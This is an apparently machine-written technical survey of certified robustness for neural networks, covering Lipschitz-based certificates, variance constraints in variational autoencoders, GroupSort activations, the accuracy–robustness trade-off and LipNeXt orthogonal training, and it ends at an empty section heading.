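# Certifying neural networks with and without Lipschitz and fixed-variance constraints

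## What a robustness certificate is, and where Lipschitz constants and variances enter

A robustness certificate is a proof that altering a given input within a stated distance cannot change a trained neural network's output by more than a stated amount. For an image classifier, the certificate guarantees that every copy of the picture altered within that distance receives the same label. For a model that produces images or signals, it bounds how much the result can change. Neural networks now handle perception in autonomous vehicles and help radiologists read medical images, where a good average score on test data doesn't show what happens on the worst input someone could construct.

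Most of the networks that researchers certify are chains of layers. A layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function called the activation. The most common activation, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A classifier's last layer produces one score per class, and the classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the correct class scores poorly.

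### Surviving attacks and having a proof

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a network err. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to two groups. Biggio and colleagues showed in 2013 that deliberately altered inputs could evade neural networks and support vector machines, an older type of classifier. Szegedy and colleagues independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers. The changes to an image can be too small to notice. They take little computation to find but rarely occur by chance, so a test with random noise will usually miss them.

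A robustness claim covers changes to the input up to a maximum size ε, called the perturbation radius. This size is usually measured in one of two norms. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change across all pixels. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any single pixel, so ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞ allows every pixel to shift by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps at once.

The standard defense is adversarial training. For each training example, an attack algorithm searches within ε for a perturbation that raises the loss, and the network then trains on the altered example. This makes networks much harder to fool, but the search may miss the worst perturbation, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Robustness of this kind is empirical, meaning that researchers establish it by attacking the finished model. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*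 (2026) notes that stronger attacks provide stronger evidence. Such evidence has a poor record. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) report in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that many of the defenses accepted at one major machine-learning conference in 2018 were found to give inadequate protection soon after the acceptances came out.

Certified training instead minimizes an upper bound on the worst-case loss, or restricts the network to a family that is easy to certify. If the upper bound is low enough to guarantee that the correct class keeps the highest score, no attack within ε can succeed, including attacks not yet invented.

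Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, measured the same networks both ways. They first trained a "teacher" network adversarially. They then trained a "student" of identical architecture to imitate the teacher on attacked inputs while also minimizing a provable upper bound. The results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, were as follows (percent of test images, ℓ∞ radius):

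| Radius ε | Network | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67 | 72.41 | about 0 |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21 | 68.39 | 65.08 |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55 | 41.99 | about 0 |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69 | 36.69 | 35.84 |

The last column is certified robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have a proof of stability at radius ε. It is a lower bound on true robust accuracy, because an input without a proof may still be stable. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on inputs that survived this one. At ε = 2/255, the student's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 65.08% and 68.39%, and the teacher's between about 0 and 72.41%. The teacher may well be more robust than the student, but we can't tell from these measurements. The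 teacher's lower bound comes from a short trial in which the verification program failed to settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Exact verification of a ReLU network is NP-hard, and the programs that attempt it can take exponential time.

A classifier can therefore be robust but hard to certify, or easy to certify but not robust. Brau and colleagues give a linear classifier as an example of the second case. A simple formula gives the distance from an input to its decision boundary, so it is trivial to certify, but if the boundary runs close to the data, the certified distances are tiny. They also point out that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. If a network confidently mislabels an image, a certificate guarantees only that it also mislabels every nearby image. Certified accuracy therefore counts an input only if the prediction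 is both correct and provably stable.

### The Lipschitz certificate

One cheap way to get a proof is to know how steep the network is. The Lipschitz constant L of a function f is the smallest number for which

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

holds for every pair of inputs x and x′. With L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3, wherever one starts. A network with L no greater than 1 is a 1-Lipschitz network, and its output never moves further than its input.

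To turn L into a guarantee about a label, take the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. The prediction can change only if that gap closes. Suppose the list of scores moves a Euclidean distance d. The gap shrinks fastest when the top score falls by d/√2 and the runner-up rises by d/√2, which closes it by √2·d. Since an input change of size ε moves the scores by at most L·ε, it closes the gap by at most √2·L·ε. The prediction is therefore safe within

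certified radius = (top score − runner-up score) / (√2 · L).

Tsuzuku and colleagues proved this form of the certificate for ℓ2 perturbations. For ℓ∞ perturbations, with L also measured in ℓ∞, a factor of 2 replaces √2. The calculation takes one ordinary run of the network, which produces the scores. A gap of 0.5 in a network with L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.5/1.414, or about 0.354.

The certified radius depends only on the ratio of the score gap to L. Multiplying all the scores by ten multiplies both the gap and L by ten, so the radius doesn't change. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses this fact to show that dividing any network's scores by its own L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions, and therefore the same accuracy and resistance to attack. The 1 in "1-Lipschitz" is thus a convention. A useful certificate needs a reliable value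 of L and score gaps that are large relative to it.

Getting that value is harder than the formula suggests. For a single linear layer the answer is exact: its Lipschitz constant in ℓ2 is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector (formally, its largest singular value). Activations add little. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, list a constant of 1 for ReLU and for the hyperbolic tangent, and ¼ for the sigmoid. For layers in sequence the constants multiply, which gives the product bound:

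L ≤ (norm of layer 1) × (norm of layer 2) × … × (norm of the last layer),

provided that no activation has a constant above 1. The reasoning is simple. If one layer at most doubles distances and the next at most triples them, the pair can stretch a distance at most sixfold. The inequality is often far from tight, however, because the direction that the first layer stretches most is seldom the direction that the next layer stretches most.

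Depth can shrink the certified radius sharply. Ten layers of spectral norm 2 give a product bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so the score gap of 0.5 that earlier gave a radius of 0.354 now gives 0.354/1,024, or about 0.00035, which is too small to offer practical protection. If every layer has norm 1, the product stays at 1 at any depth.

### Why designers constrain L during training

Existing measurements suggest that training a network in the usual way and measuring L afterwards is not enough to give a useful certificate. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) reports computed bounds for the image networks AlexNet and GoogleNet, up to their last convolutional layer, of 2.51 × 10³ and 9.67 × 10¹² respectively. The largest stretch observed between sampled inputs was 7.32 × 10⁻³ for AlexNet and 4.84 × 10⁻² for GoogleNet. Sampling can miss the inputs where the stretch is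 greatest, so each true constant lies between the sampled figure and the computed bound, but for GoogleNet these differ by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁴. A certificate based on the larger figure would be worthless, and computing the exact constant of a trained network is NP-hard.

Tsuzuku and colleagues broke the slack down into its parts. For each input they compared four quantities, each at least as large as the one before:

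- the radius that the product bound certifies;
- the radius that the true global L would certify;
- the radius that the local L would certify, where "local" means the steepest slope near that one input;
- the smallest perturbation that actually fools the network.

On a network trained without any control of L, they estimated the successive ratios at 39.9, 1.13 and 1.82. These ratios suggest that the layer-by-layer product bound caused nearly all of the loss, far more than using one global number for all inputs. The split is approximate because they could only estimate the true constants from the steepest gradients they found.

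Ordinary training does not penalize steepness, and ordinary networks really are steep, so a better measurement of the Lipschitz constant L would not be enough on its own. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers around one CIFAR-10 image. A standard ResNet-56 has a score gap of 10.2, which looks very safe, but the gap falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07 in one direction. Even perfect knowledge of the ResNet's L could not have produced a certificate larger than that. The other classifier is 1-Lipschitz, so its gap falls slowly, at a bounded rate, and it certifies a radius of about 0.24.

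Designers therefore make L part of training. They can build every layer so that its norm cannot exceed 1, or leave the layers unconstrained and let the loss depend on L. In the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, training adds √2·c·L to every score except that of the correct class, where c is the radius the designer wants. With c = 0.1 and L = 10, this raises each wrong class's score by about 1.41, and training can lower the loss only by widening the gaps between the correct class's score and the others or by reducing L. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) instead adds a "reject" output, whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach within distance ε of the input, given the Lipschitz bounds. An input is certified exactly when another output scores higher than the reject output.

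Limiting L can reduce accuracy. Tsuzuku and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which c grows very large and the best solution becomes a constant function, which is perfectly robust but useless as a classifier. Every method that limits L involves a compromise between that function and an accurate but steep one.

The proof also holds only if the program computes it correctly. The usual algorithm for the spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for the reject-output method while formally verifying a certifier of this type. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the handwritten-digit test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that distance.

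### What changes when a model samples

Everything so far assumes that the same input always gives the same output. Some models draw random numbers on every run, so it is impossible to prove that their output does not change, even when the input stays the same.

The main example is the variational autoencoder (VAE), a model that learns to compress data and to generate more of it. It has two networks, an encoder and a decoder. The encoder maps an input x to a Gaussian distribution over a latent space, which usually has far fewer dimensions than the data. It outputs two lists of numbers, the encoder mean μ(x), which sets the center of the Gaussian, and the encoder variance σ²(x), which sets its spread in each direction. The model then draws a random point z from that Gaussian, and the decoder turns z into a reconstruction of x. The model also has a prior, a fixed distribution over the latent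 space that is usually a standard Gaussian. To generate new data, the model draws z from the prior and decodes it.

Training maximizes the evidence lower bound (ELBO), which is the expected log-probability of the original input given the sampled z, minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) between the encoder's Gaussian and the prior. The first term favors accurate reconstruction, and the second penalizes Gaussians that differ from the prior. A small variance makes the code for each input precise and the reconstruction sharp, but the divergence grows as the variance shrinks toward zero. An encoder that learns its variance can balance these effects differently for each input.

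VAEs can also be attacked. An attacker can look for a small perturbation that makes the model reconstruct a different picture, or one that moves the reconstruction as far as possible. Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, explain why the classifier's criterion fails here. Reconstructions are continuous, so almost any change to the input changes them a little, and even two runs on the same input differ. A guarantee therefore needs an output tolerance r and a failure probability δ as well as ε. The tolerance r is how far a reconstruction may move before it counts as damage, and δ is the chance, over the model's own sampling, that the guarantee does not hold. The guarantee is that, for every x′ within ε of x, a reconstruction of x′ lies within r of a reconstruction of x with probability at least 1 − δ.

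The probability in this statement comes only from the model's random draws. The guarantee must hold even for the worst x′ the attacker can pick.

The role of the variance is easiest to see with no attack at all. Two draws from the same Gaussian lie some distance apart, and the decoder can stretch that distance by up to its own Lipschitz constant, a. For an unperturbed input, the simpler of the two bounds that Barrett and colleagues derive puts the failure probability at no more than

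4a²‖σ(x)‖² / r²,

where σ(x) lists the standard deviations, the square roots of the variances. With a = 1 and r = 1, a spread of ‖σ(x)‖ = 0.1 uses up a failure probability of 0.04 before any attacker has done anything. At a spread of 0.5 the expression reaches 1, and the bound guarantees nothing.

An attack can shift the center of the Gaussian, and it can also change the width if the encoder computes the width from the input. A bound on the damage then needs a Lipschitz constant for the variance branch as well as for the mean, and it still depends on σ(x), which differs between inputs. Fixing the variance in advance removes both complications, because an attack can no longer change the width and one bound holds for all inputs, including unseen ones. This is the technical reason for the restriction, which otherwise has little to recommend it because it prevents the model from encoding some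 inputs more precisely than others.

### Three meanings of "unconstrained"

Papers on certifying "unconstrained" models can use that word in different senses, and a method that is unconstrained in one sense may be restricted in another.

Certifying a network "without Lipschitz constraints" most often means that it has ordinary layers, with no cap on any layer's norm. Interval bound propagation (IBP) certifies such networks by pushing a box of possible inputs through the network to get a box containing every possible output. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that IBP-based methods currently give the best results in certified training, although the boxes are a loose approximation. Networks without Lipschitz constraints can still lose accuracy when trained this way. Melis and colleagues used IBP to train a student network with no Lipschitz restriction,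 and at ε = 2/255 it was 9.46 percentage points less accurate on clean images than its teacher, which had exactly the same layers.

For models that sample, "unconstrained" can also mean that the variance isn't fixed. A VAE may learn its variance for each input but have Lipschitz-constrained layers, or have a fixed variance but ordinary layers. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (Xu, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error over chosen regions of latent space instead of bounding Lipschitz constants. Randomized smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, works with any base classifier, but the user has to choose the noise level.

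A certificate limits how much the certified function can vary near the input, so no method can let that function vary arbitrarily fast there. For a VAE, the limit is part of the definition: input changes of up to ε move the reconstruction by no more than r, apart from a failure probability δ. For a classifier, Leino and colleagues prove that two inputs with different labels, both certified at radius ε, must lie more than 2ε apart. Otherwise, the midpoint between them would fall inside both certified regions and need two labels. For randomized smoothing, Brau and colleagues show that the smoothed class probability, after a standard rescaling, is 1/σ-Lipschitz however sharply the base network varies, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

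The limit applies to the function that the certificate covers, which is not always the network's raw output. A classifier's scores can vary widely inside a certified region as long as the same class keeps the highest score. However, Leino and colleagues prove that if local slopes suffice to certify a finite set of inputs, some other classifier gives the same predictions on those inputs and certifies all of them with a single global Lipschitz constant. They build it from distances to the boundaries between the classes. The proof shows only that this classifier exists, and they warn that training may not easily find a network that matches it.

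## Sorting activations: what a 1-Lipschitz network can represent

A network whose layers all have norm 1 or less computes a 1-Lipschitz function, but plain ReLU networks with this constraint cannot approximate every 1-Lipschitz function. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) traced this limitation to the activation and proposed one that sorts its inputs instead of replacing negative ones with zero.

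### The absolute value by hand

The function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so it is 1-Lipschitz and uses the whole allowance. A ReLU network computes it with two hidden units:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

The first layer multiplies x by the column (1, −1), and the second applies the row (1, 1). Both have norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. Bringing both norms down to 1 requires dividing each layer by √2, and the network then computes |x|/2.

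A network can represent |x| at full slope with a product bound of 1 if it sorts its two hidden values, larger first, instead of applying ReLU. The first layer has norm 1 and produces the pair (x/√2, −x/√2). Sorting turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2). The last layer has weights (1/√2, −1/√2), also of norm 1, and outputs |x|/2 + |x|/2 = |x|. For x = −3, the hidden values are −2.12 and 2.12, the sort swaps them, and the output is 3.

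This operation, GroupSort, divides the values in a layer into groups of fixed size and sorts each group. It is called MaxMin when the groups have size two and FullSort when one group covers the whole layer. Sorting two vectors never moves them further apart, so GroupSort is 1-Lipschitz in the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It can also reproduce ReLU, because sorting the pair (x, 0) gives ReLU(x) as the first entry.

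### Where ReLU loses slope

The gradient of a network with one output lists the slope of that output along each input coordinate, and its Euclidean length is the network's steepness at a given input. Computing the gradient starts with the last layer's weights and works backward through the network. A layer of norm 1 or less cannot lengthen the gradient. ReLU zeroes the entries for units with negative inputs, which usually shortens it. GroupSort only reorders the entries, so the length stays the same.

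Anil and colleagues formalized this in a theorem about networks whose weight matrices all have spectral norm at most 1 and whose activation acts on each unit separately, never decreases, and has slope at most 1. ReLU, the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent all meet these conditions on the activation. If the gradient of such a network has length 1 almost everywhere, the network is a linear function.

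The proof works backward from the last layer. Let w₁, w₂, … be that layer's weights and s₁, s₂, … the slopes of the activations that feed it, each between 0 and 1. The earlier layers can't lengthen the gradient, so it can have length 1 only if w₁²s₁² + w₂²s₂² + … = 1. But w₁² + w₂² + … is at most 1, so every unit with a nonzero weight must have slope exactly 1. The activation therefore leaves those units unchanged, and the last two layers combine into a single linear layer. The same argument then applies to the layer before, and so on back to the input. Since |x| has slope 1 or −1 almost everywhere and is not linear, no such network represents it exactly.

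The weights also matter, because a matrix of spectral norm 1 can preserve length in one direction and shrink all the others. Anil and colleagues therefore kept their matrices orthonormal, so that all singular values equal 1. They proved that a network with gradient length 1 almost everywhere can still compute the same function under this constraint.

To measure the effect of the activation, they used the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one has to move probability mass to turn one distribution into another. It equals the largest difference in average value that any 1-Lipschitz function can show between the two distributions. A 1-Lipschitz network trained to maximize that difference gives a lower bound, and a more expressive network gets closer to the true value. One test placed the first distribution at the origin and the second on a sphere of radius 1 around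 it. The true distance is 1, and the best function is a cone of slope 1. The networks reached these values:

| Input dimensions | Depth | ReLU | MaxMin | FullSort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 128 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 3 | 0.46 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 512 | 7 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 1.00 |

The cone is about the least favorable target for ReLU, since it requires the full slope everywhere. A classifier doesn't, and MaxMin's gains over ReLU in classification were small and uneven. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, MaxMin networks with orthonormal weights misclassified 1.25% of test images and ReLU networks 1.54%. When the ∞-norm of the weights was limited instead, MaxMin networks misclassified 2.28% and ReLU networks 2.25%. ReLU classifiers still lost some slope. When the constraint allowed a Lipschitz constant of 10, Anil and colleagues observed a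 steepness closer to 8 on the training data. Under tighter constraints, up to about a tenth of the ReLU units were active on every input, so they added no nonlinearity.

### Harder limits in ℓ∞

To certify a network against ℓ∞ perturbations, designers limit the ∞-norm of each weight matrix, which is the largest sum of absolute values in any row. Huster, Chiang and Chadha showed in 2018 that this constraint restricts what ReLU networks can represent even further. As González-Sanz, Kunkel and Langer (2026) restate the result in *Approximation and estimation with Lipschitz-constrained GroupSort2 networks*, ReLU networks cannot approximate |x| arbitrarily well on the interval from −1 to 1, at any width or depth, if the product of the ∞-norms is at most 1.

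A short calculation bounds how closely these ReLU networks can approximate |x|. For each unit, let a be the change in its value when the input moves from 0 to 1, and b the change when the input moves from 0 to −1. In the first layer a = −b, and both are at most 1 in size. Throughout the network, |a|, |b| and |a + b| stay at or below 1. A linear layer preserves these bounds because the absolute values of its weights sum to at most 1 in each row. ReLU preserves them because it can shrink a change but never enlarge it or reverse its sign. At the output, a + b equals f(1) + f(−1) − 2f(0), so this expression is at most 1. For |x| it equals 2, so the network must be wrong by at least ¼ at one of the three points. The function |x|/2 + ¼, which has half the slope of |x|, has a maximum error of exactly ¼, so no network in this class can do better.

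The gap widens with the number of inputs. Consider the logical OR of d inputs that are each 0 or 1. The all-zero vector is at ℓ∞ distance 1 from each of the d vectors with a single 1, so the best possible certified radius is ½. The function max(x₁, …, x_d) with its threshold at ½ achieves this radius. Suppose instead that a network has weight matrices with ∞-norms of at most 1 and an activation of slope at most 1 that acts on each unit separately. For any unit, add up the absolute changes in its value caused by switching on each input alone. In the first layer, these changes are the absolute values of the weights in the unit's row, so they sum to at most 1. The activations and later layers cannot raise the sum above 1, so the smallest of the d changes at the output is at most 1/d. Two vectors on opposite sides of the threshold whose scores differ by at most 1/d cannot both have a certified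 radius above 1/(2d). With 3,072 inputs, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image, this limit is about 0.00016, compared with 0.5 for the max function.

In *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness*, Zhang, Jiang, He and Wang (2022) used such Boolean functions to study ℓ∞ Lipschitz networks. They attributed GroupSort's success to its use of order statistics such as the maximum. Sorting in pairs finds the largest of 3,072 numbers in twelve rounds. The weights only move values around, so each layer keeps norm 1.

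The factor of 3,072 is specific to the OR problem and doesn't carry over to real images. The limitation in these examples comes from the layer-by-layer Lipschitz bound. A ReLU network without norm limits can compute the maximum exactly, since max(x, y) = x + ReLU(y − x), and this function has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is too loose to prove this, and a ReLU network restricted to a product of 1 can't represent the maximum.

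### What sorting networks can approximate

Repairing |x| and the maximum would be of limited use if other functions stayed out of reach. Anil and colleagues ruled that out for networks with one output, using a variant of a classical theorem about approximation, the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. Their restricted version concerns a set A of 1-Lipschitz functions on a closed and bounded region (more generally, a compact metric space with at least two points). It has two conditions:

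- whenever f and g are in A, so are max(f, g) and min(f, g);
- for any two different points x and y, and any two values no further apart than x and y are, some function in A takes those values at those points.

Then for every 1-Lipschitz function g on the region and every tolerance η > 0, some function in A is within η of g at every point.

The proof shows why maxima and minima are enough. For any two points x and y, the second condition supplies a function that agrees with g at both, so it stays below g + η near y. With x fixed, finitely many of these neighborhoods cover the region because it is compact. The minimum of the corresponding functions lies below g + η everywhere and still agrees with g at x. Each such minimum lies above g − η near its own x, so by compactness the maximum of finitely many of them lies above g − η everywhere, and it stays below g + η.

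GroupSort networks meet both conditions. A single linear layer can pass through any two permitted values. Two networks f and g can be placed side by side in a larger network, so that the last hidden layer contains the pair (f, g). A final sort gives their maximum and minimum, and the output layer selects one.

This construction depends on which matrix norms are constrained. The theorem covers Euclidean distance between inputs, but it requires each row of the first matrix to have Euclidean length at most 1 and every later matrix to have ∞-norm at most 1. Placing two networks side by side keeps within these limits because it adds rows without lengthening any, but it can exceed a limit on the spectral norm, since two stacked matrices of spectral norm 1 can have a joint norm of √2. Anil and colleagues left open whether GroupSort networks with spectral norms of 1 can approximate every 1-Lipschitz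 function, although they found no function on which such networks failed in practice. Béthune and colleagues define their networks by the norms in the theorem, but in their experiments they train with orthogonal matrices because those work better.

The theorem also doesn't limit the size of the network. González-Sanz and colleagues give a limit for smooth targets. With q inputs and a target of smoothness α (roughly, the number of bounded derivatives), a GroupSort network needs on the order of η^(−q/α) weights to come within η of the target, and its Lipschitz constant stays below a bound that doesn't depend on η. With ten inputs, halving the error multiplies the number of weights by about 2¹⁰ = 1,024 if α = 1, and by about 4 if α = 5. For inputs with as many dimensions as an image, a guarantee that covers every function of low smoothness requires too many weights to be useful, so any success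 networks have on images must come from the targets being much simpler than the worst case.

### ReLU with a skip connection

ReLU can reach full slope after all if it is not the only path through the layer. A residual network adds each layer's input back to its output, and Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied residual layers of the form

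x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b), with the spectral norm of W at most 1.

Such a layer is one step of gradient descent on a convex function, with a step short enough that two points never move apart. It is therefore 1-Lipschitz. Take two inputs, b = 0 and the single row W = (−1/√2, 1/√2). The layer then computes

(x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), x₂ − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)),

which is (max(x₁, x₂), min(x₁, x₂)). That is exactly a sort of the pair. The input (1, 3), for example, becomes (3, 1). Where ReLU is off, the skip connection passes the input through untouched, and where it is on, the layer swaps the two values. The gradient keeps its length either way.

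From this, Murari and colleagues proved that these networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, in the Euclidean norm, if width and depth may grow. Brau and colleagues take the result as evidence that a residual term is enough for expressiveness in the layers that certified networks now use. However, the theorem doesn't explicitly limit the linear map that leads into the first residual layer. It requires only that the network as a whole be 1-Lipschitz, which is hard to enforce in training. Practitioners instead cap the norm of the first linear map at 1, and Murari and colleagues state that their theory doesn't show that the capped networks can still approximate every such function.

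Their second theorem closes this gap with a new architecture that has an explicit norm limit on every part and a width of only d + 3 for d inputs. The network carries a copy of its input through the layers and uses the other three units in each layer to store intermediate results. It computes one linear piece of the target at a time and keeps running minima and maxima.

The theory is incomplete for networks with several outputs, and according to Brau and colleagues the general case is unknown. Anil and colleagues extend their theorem to vector outputs if both input and output distances use the ℓ∞ norm. In the Euclidean norm, Murari and colleagues show that their first type of network can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with vector outputs, but the approximating networks need not be 1-Lipschitz themselves, so they lack the certificate. Running one scalar network per output doesn't solve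 the problem. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods*, a 2026 paper on differential equations that uses GroupSort networks this way, bounds the Euclidean Lipschitz constant of m parallel networks only by √m times the constant of each.

A classifier loses less from this than a model that outputs a signal or an image. If each class score is individually 1-Lipschitz, the gap between any two scores shrinks by at most 2 per unit of input distance. The certified radius is therefore the gap divided by 2 instead of √2, which makes it about 29% smaller regardless of the number of classes.

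### Whether the constraint costs a classifier anything

Huster and colleagues concluded that Lipschitz-based defenses "suffer from some representational limitations", and Béthune and colleagues quote that sentence as an example of a misconception. Both have a point, because they are discussing different things. The impossibility results apply to networks that combine norm-limited layers with activations that act on one unit at a time. They don't settle whether the set of all 1-Lipschitz functions is too small for classification.

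1-Lipschitz functions can represent every decision boundary that an unconstrained network can draw, because dividing the network's output by its Lipschitz constant L changes no decision. For two classes, Béthune and colleagues single out the signed distance to the boundary, which is positive on one side, negative on the other, and has slope 1 almost everywhere. Its certificate equals the true distance to the nearest adversarial example, so no better certificate exists for a given boundary. The constraint does limit regression, where the values themselves matter. For example, no 1-Lipschitz function can follow x² where the slope of x² exceeds 1.

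To test flexibility, Béthune and colleagues trained a 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, after replacing the labels with random ones. The network reached 99.96% accuracy, which it could only have done by memorizing the labels. Neither this result nor the rescaling argument shows whether 1-Lipschitz networks are robust, though. Rescaling a steep network leaves its certified radii as small as before.

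Béthune and colleagues attribute much of the low accuracy reported for 1-Lipschitz networks to the loss function. With two classes labeled +1 and −1, the standard cross-entropy loss on a score f(x) with label y is log(1 + exp(−T·y·f(x))), where the temperature T is 1 by default. An unconstrained network can push this loss toward zero by scaling up its scores, which makes its Lipschitz constant grow without limit. A 1-Lipschitz network can't scale its scores this way. Suppose an example lies so close to the other class that its score can't exceed 0.1. At T = 1, its loss is 0.644 at that score and 0.693 on the decision boundary. Training therefore lowers the loss more by widening the margins of examples that are already safe than by classifying such difficult examples correctly. At T = 100, the same two losses are 0.00005 and 0.693, so classifying the difficult example correctly removes nearly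 all of its loss.

The temperature thus controls the trade-off between a network's accuracy and its certified radius. As T approaches zero, training maximizes the average certified radius, counting the radius of a misclassified example as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier can have an error arbitrarily close to one half, even when the classes don't overlap. With a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, but the settings that favor accuracy give smaller certified radii.

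Whether accuracy and large radii are compatible depends on how far apart the classes are. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images with different labels in each of four datasets. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the distance was 0.737 for MNIST, where attacks typically use ε = 0.1, and 0.212 for CIFAR-10, where a typical ε is 0.031 (8/255). The other two datasets, house numbers and a subset of ImageNet photographs, contained a few mislabeled duplicates and very noisy images. Without these, the classes were also several times ε apart.

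Yang and colleagues show that such separation guarantees a suitable classifier by constructing one. Their classifier scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by s, where s is half the smallest distance between two classes. It predicts the class with the lowest score. A member of a class scores 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving such an input by less than s changes each score by less than 1, so the prediction stays the same. If the CIFAR-10 measurement held for all possible images in the ten classes, s would be 0.106, more than three times the radius in common use.

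That condition is strong. Yang and colleagues note that their theorem concerns the full distribution, while their measurements concern samples. The constructed classifier also needs the distance to every member of a class, including images that nobody has collected, so constructing it requires the knowledge that training is supposed to provide. Yang and colleagues also found large gaps between training and test accuracy in existing robust training methods, and concluded that the trade-off was due to those methods rather than inherent.

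Even when a robust classifier exists, a learner may be unable to find it. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove that for any training set size there is a family of classification problems that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy, and for which a simple algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. Yet every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy over the family. The family is artificial, but it shows that neither a universality theorem nor well-separated classes guarantee that a given amount of data is enough to learn a robust network. On CIFAR-10, according to Brau and colleagues, Prach and Lampert found that each doubling of the training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

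## LipNeXt: the accuracy of 1-Lipschitz image classifiers

Until recently, most 1-Lipschitz image classifiers had no more than about 32 million parameters (trainable numbers), and larger versions gained little. Much of the difficulty was in keeping the weight matrices orthogonal, meaning that they preserve the length of every vector. Designers want orthogonal matrices because they make the product bound tight for the linear layers. But an ordinary training step destroys orthogonality, and the usual ways of maintaining it take a lot of computation. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) introduced a method that takes less computation and trained networks with up to two billion parameters.

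### Keeping the weights orthogonal

Designers can enforce the constraint through the loss, the layers or the training algorithm. A penalty method adds a multiple of ‖WᵀW − I‖² to the loss, which is zero only when the weight matrix W is orthogonal. This works with almost any architecture, but the penalty competes with the classification loss, and *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network* (Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues, 2025) notes that such methods give no guarantee before they converge. Reparameterization instead trains an unrestricted matrix θ and computes the weights from it with a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1. One such formula is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), where exp(A) is the series I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …. The guarantee holds throughout training, but Brau and colleagues point out that every training pass has to evaluate the formula and differentiate through it in every layer.

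LipNeXt builds the constraint into the training algorithm. Hu and colleagues call this "constraint-free" because the algorithm trains W directly, without a penalty or an intermediate formula. The resulting network is still as restricted as any other network with orthogonal weights.

In each update, the algorithm first removes the part of the gradient that points away from the orthogonal manifold, the set of orthogonal matrices. The rest of the gradient determines a small matrix A with Aᵀ = −A. The algorithm then multiplies the current weights by exp(A). Because Aᵀ = −A, exp(A) is orthogonal, and the product of two orthogonal matrices is also orthogonal, so the weights stay on the manifold. In two dimensions, exp(A) is a rotation by a small angle.

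Computing exp(A) exactly for every update would be too slow. Large networks train with small learning rates, around 0.001, so A is small and a few terms of the series are enough. Hu and colleagues stop at A²/2 when the Frobenius norm of A (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is below 0.05, at A³/6 when it is below 0.25, and at A⁴/24 when it is below 1. They compute the full exponential only for larger updates. An update then takes at most five extra matrix multiplications.

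The shortened series does not give an exactly orthogonal matrix. For a rotation by 0.035 radians, stopping at A²/2 stretches every vector by a factor of about 1 + 1.9 × 10⁻⁷. The error is always a stretch, so it accumulates, and 10,000 such updates would give the matrix a norm of about 1.002. The algorithm therefore projects each weight matrix to the nearest orthogonal one once per epoch (a full pass through the training data), by computing the singular value decomposition and setting every singular value to 1. At regular intervals it also goes back to an earlier set of weights and applies only half of the movement since then, which stabilizes training. Leaving out the projection lowered certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 73.2% to 72.3%, and leaving out the half-steps lowered it to 72.4%.

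### Shifting pixels instead of convolving

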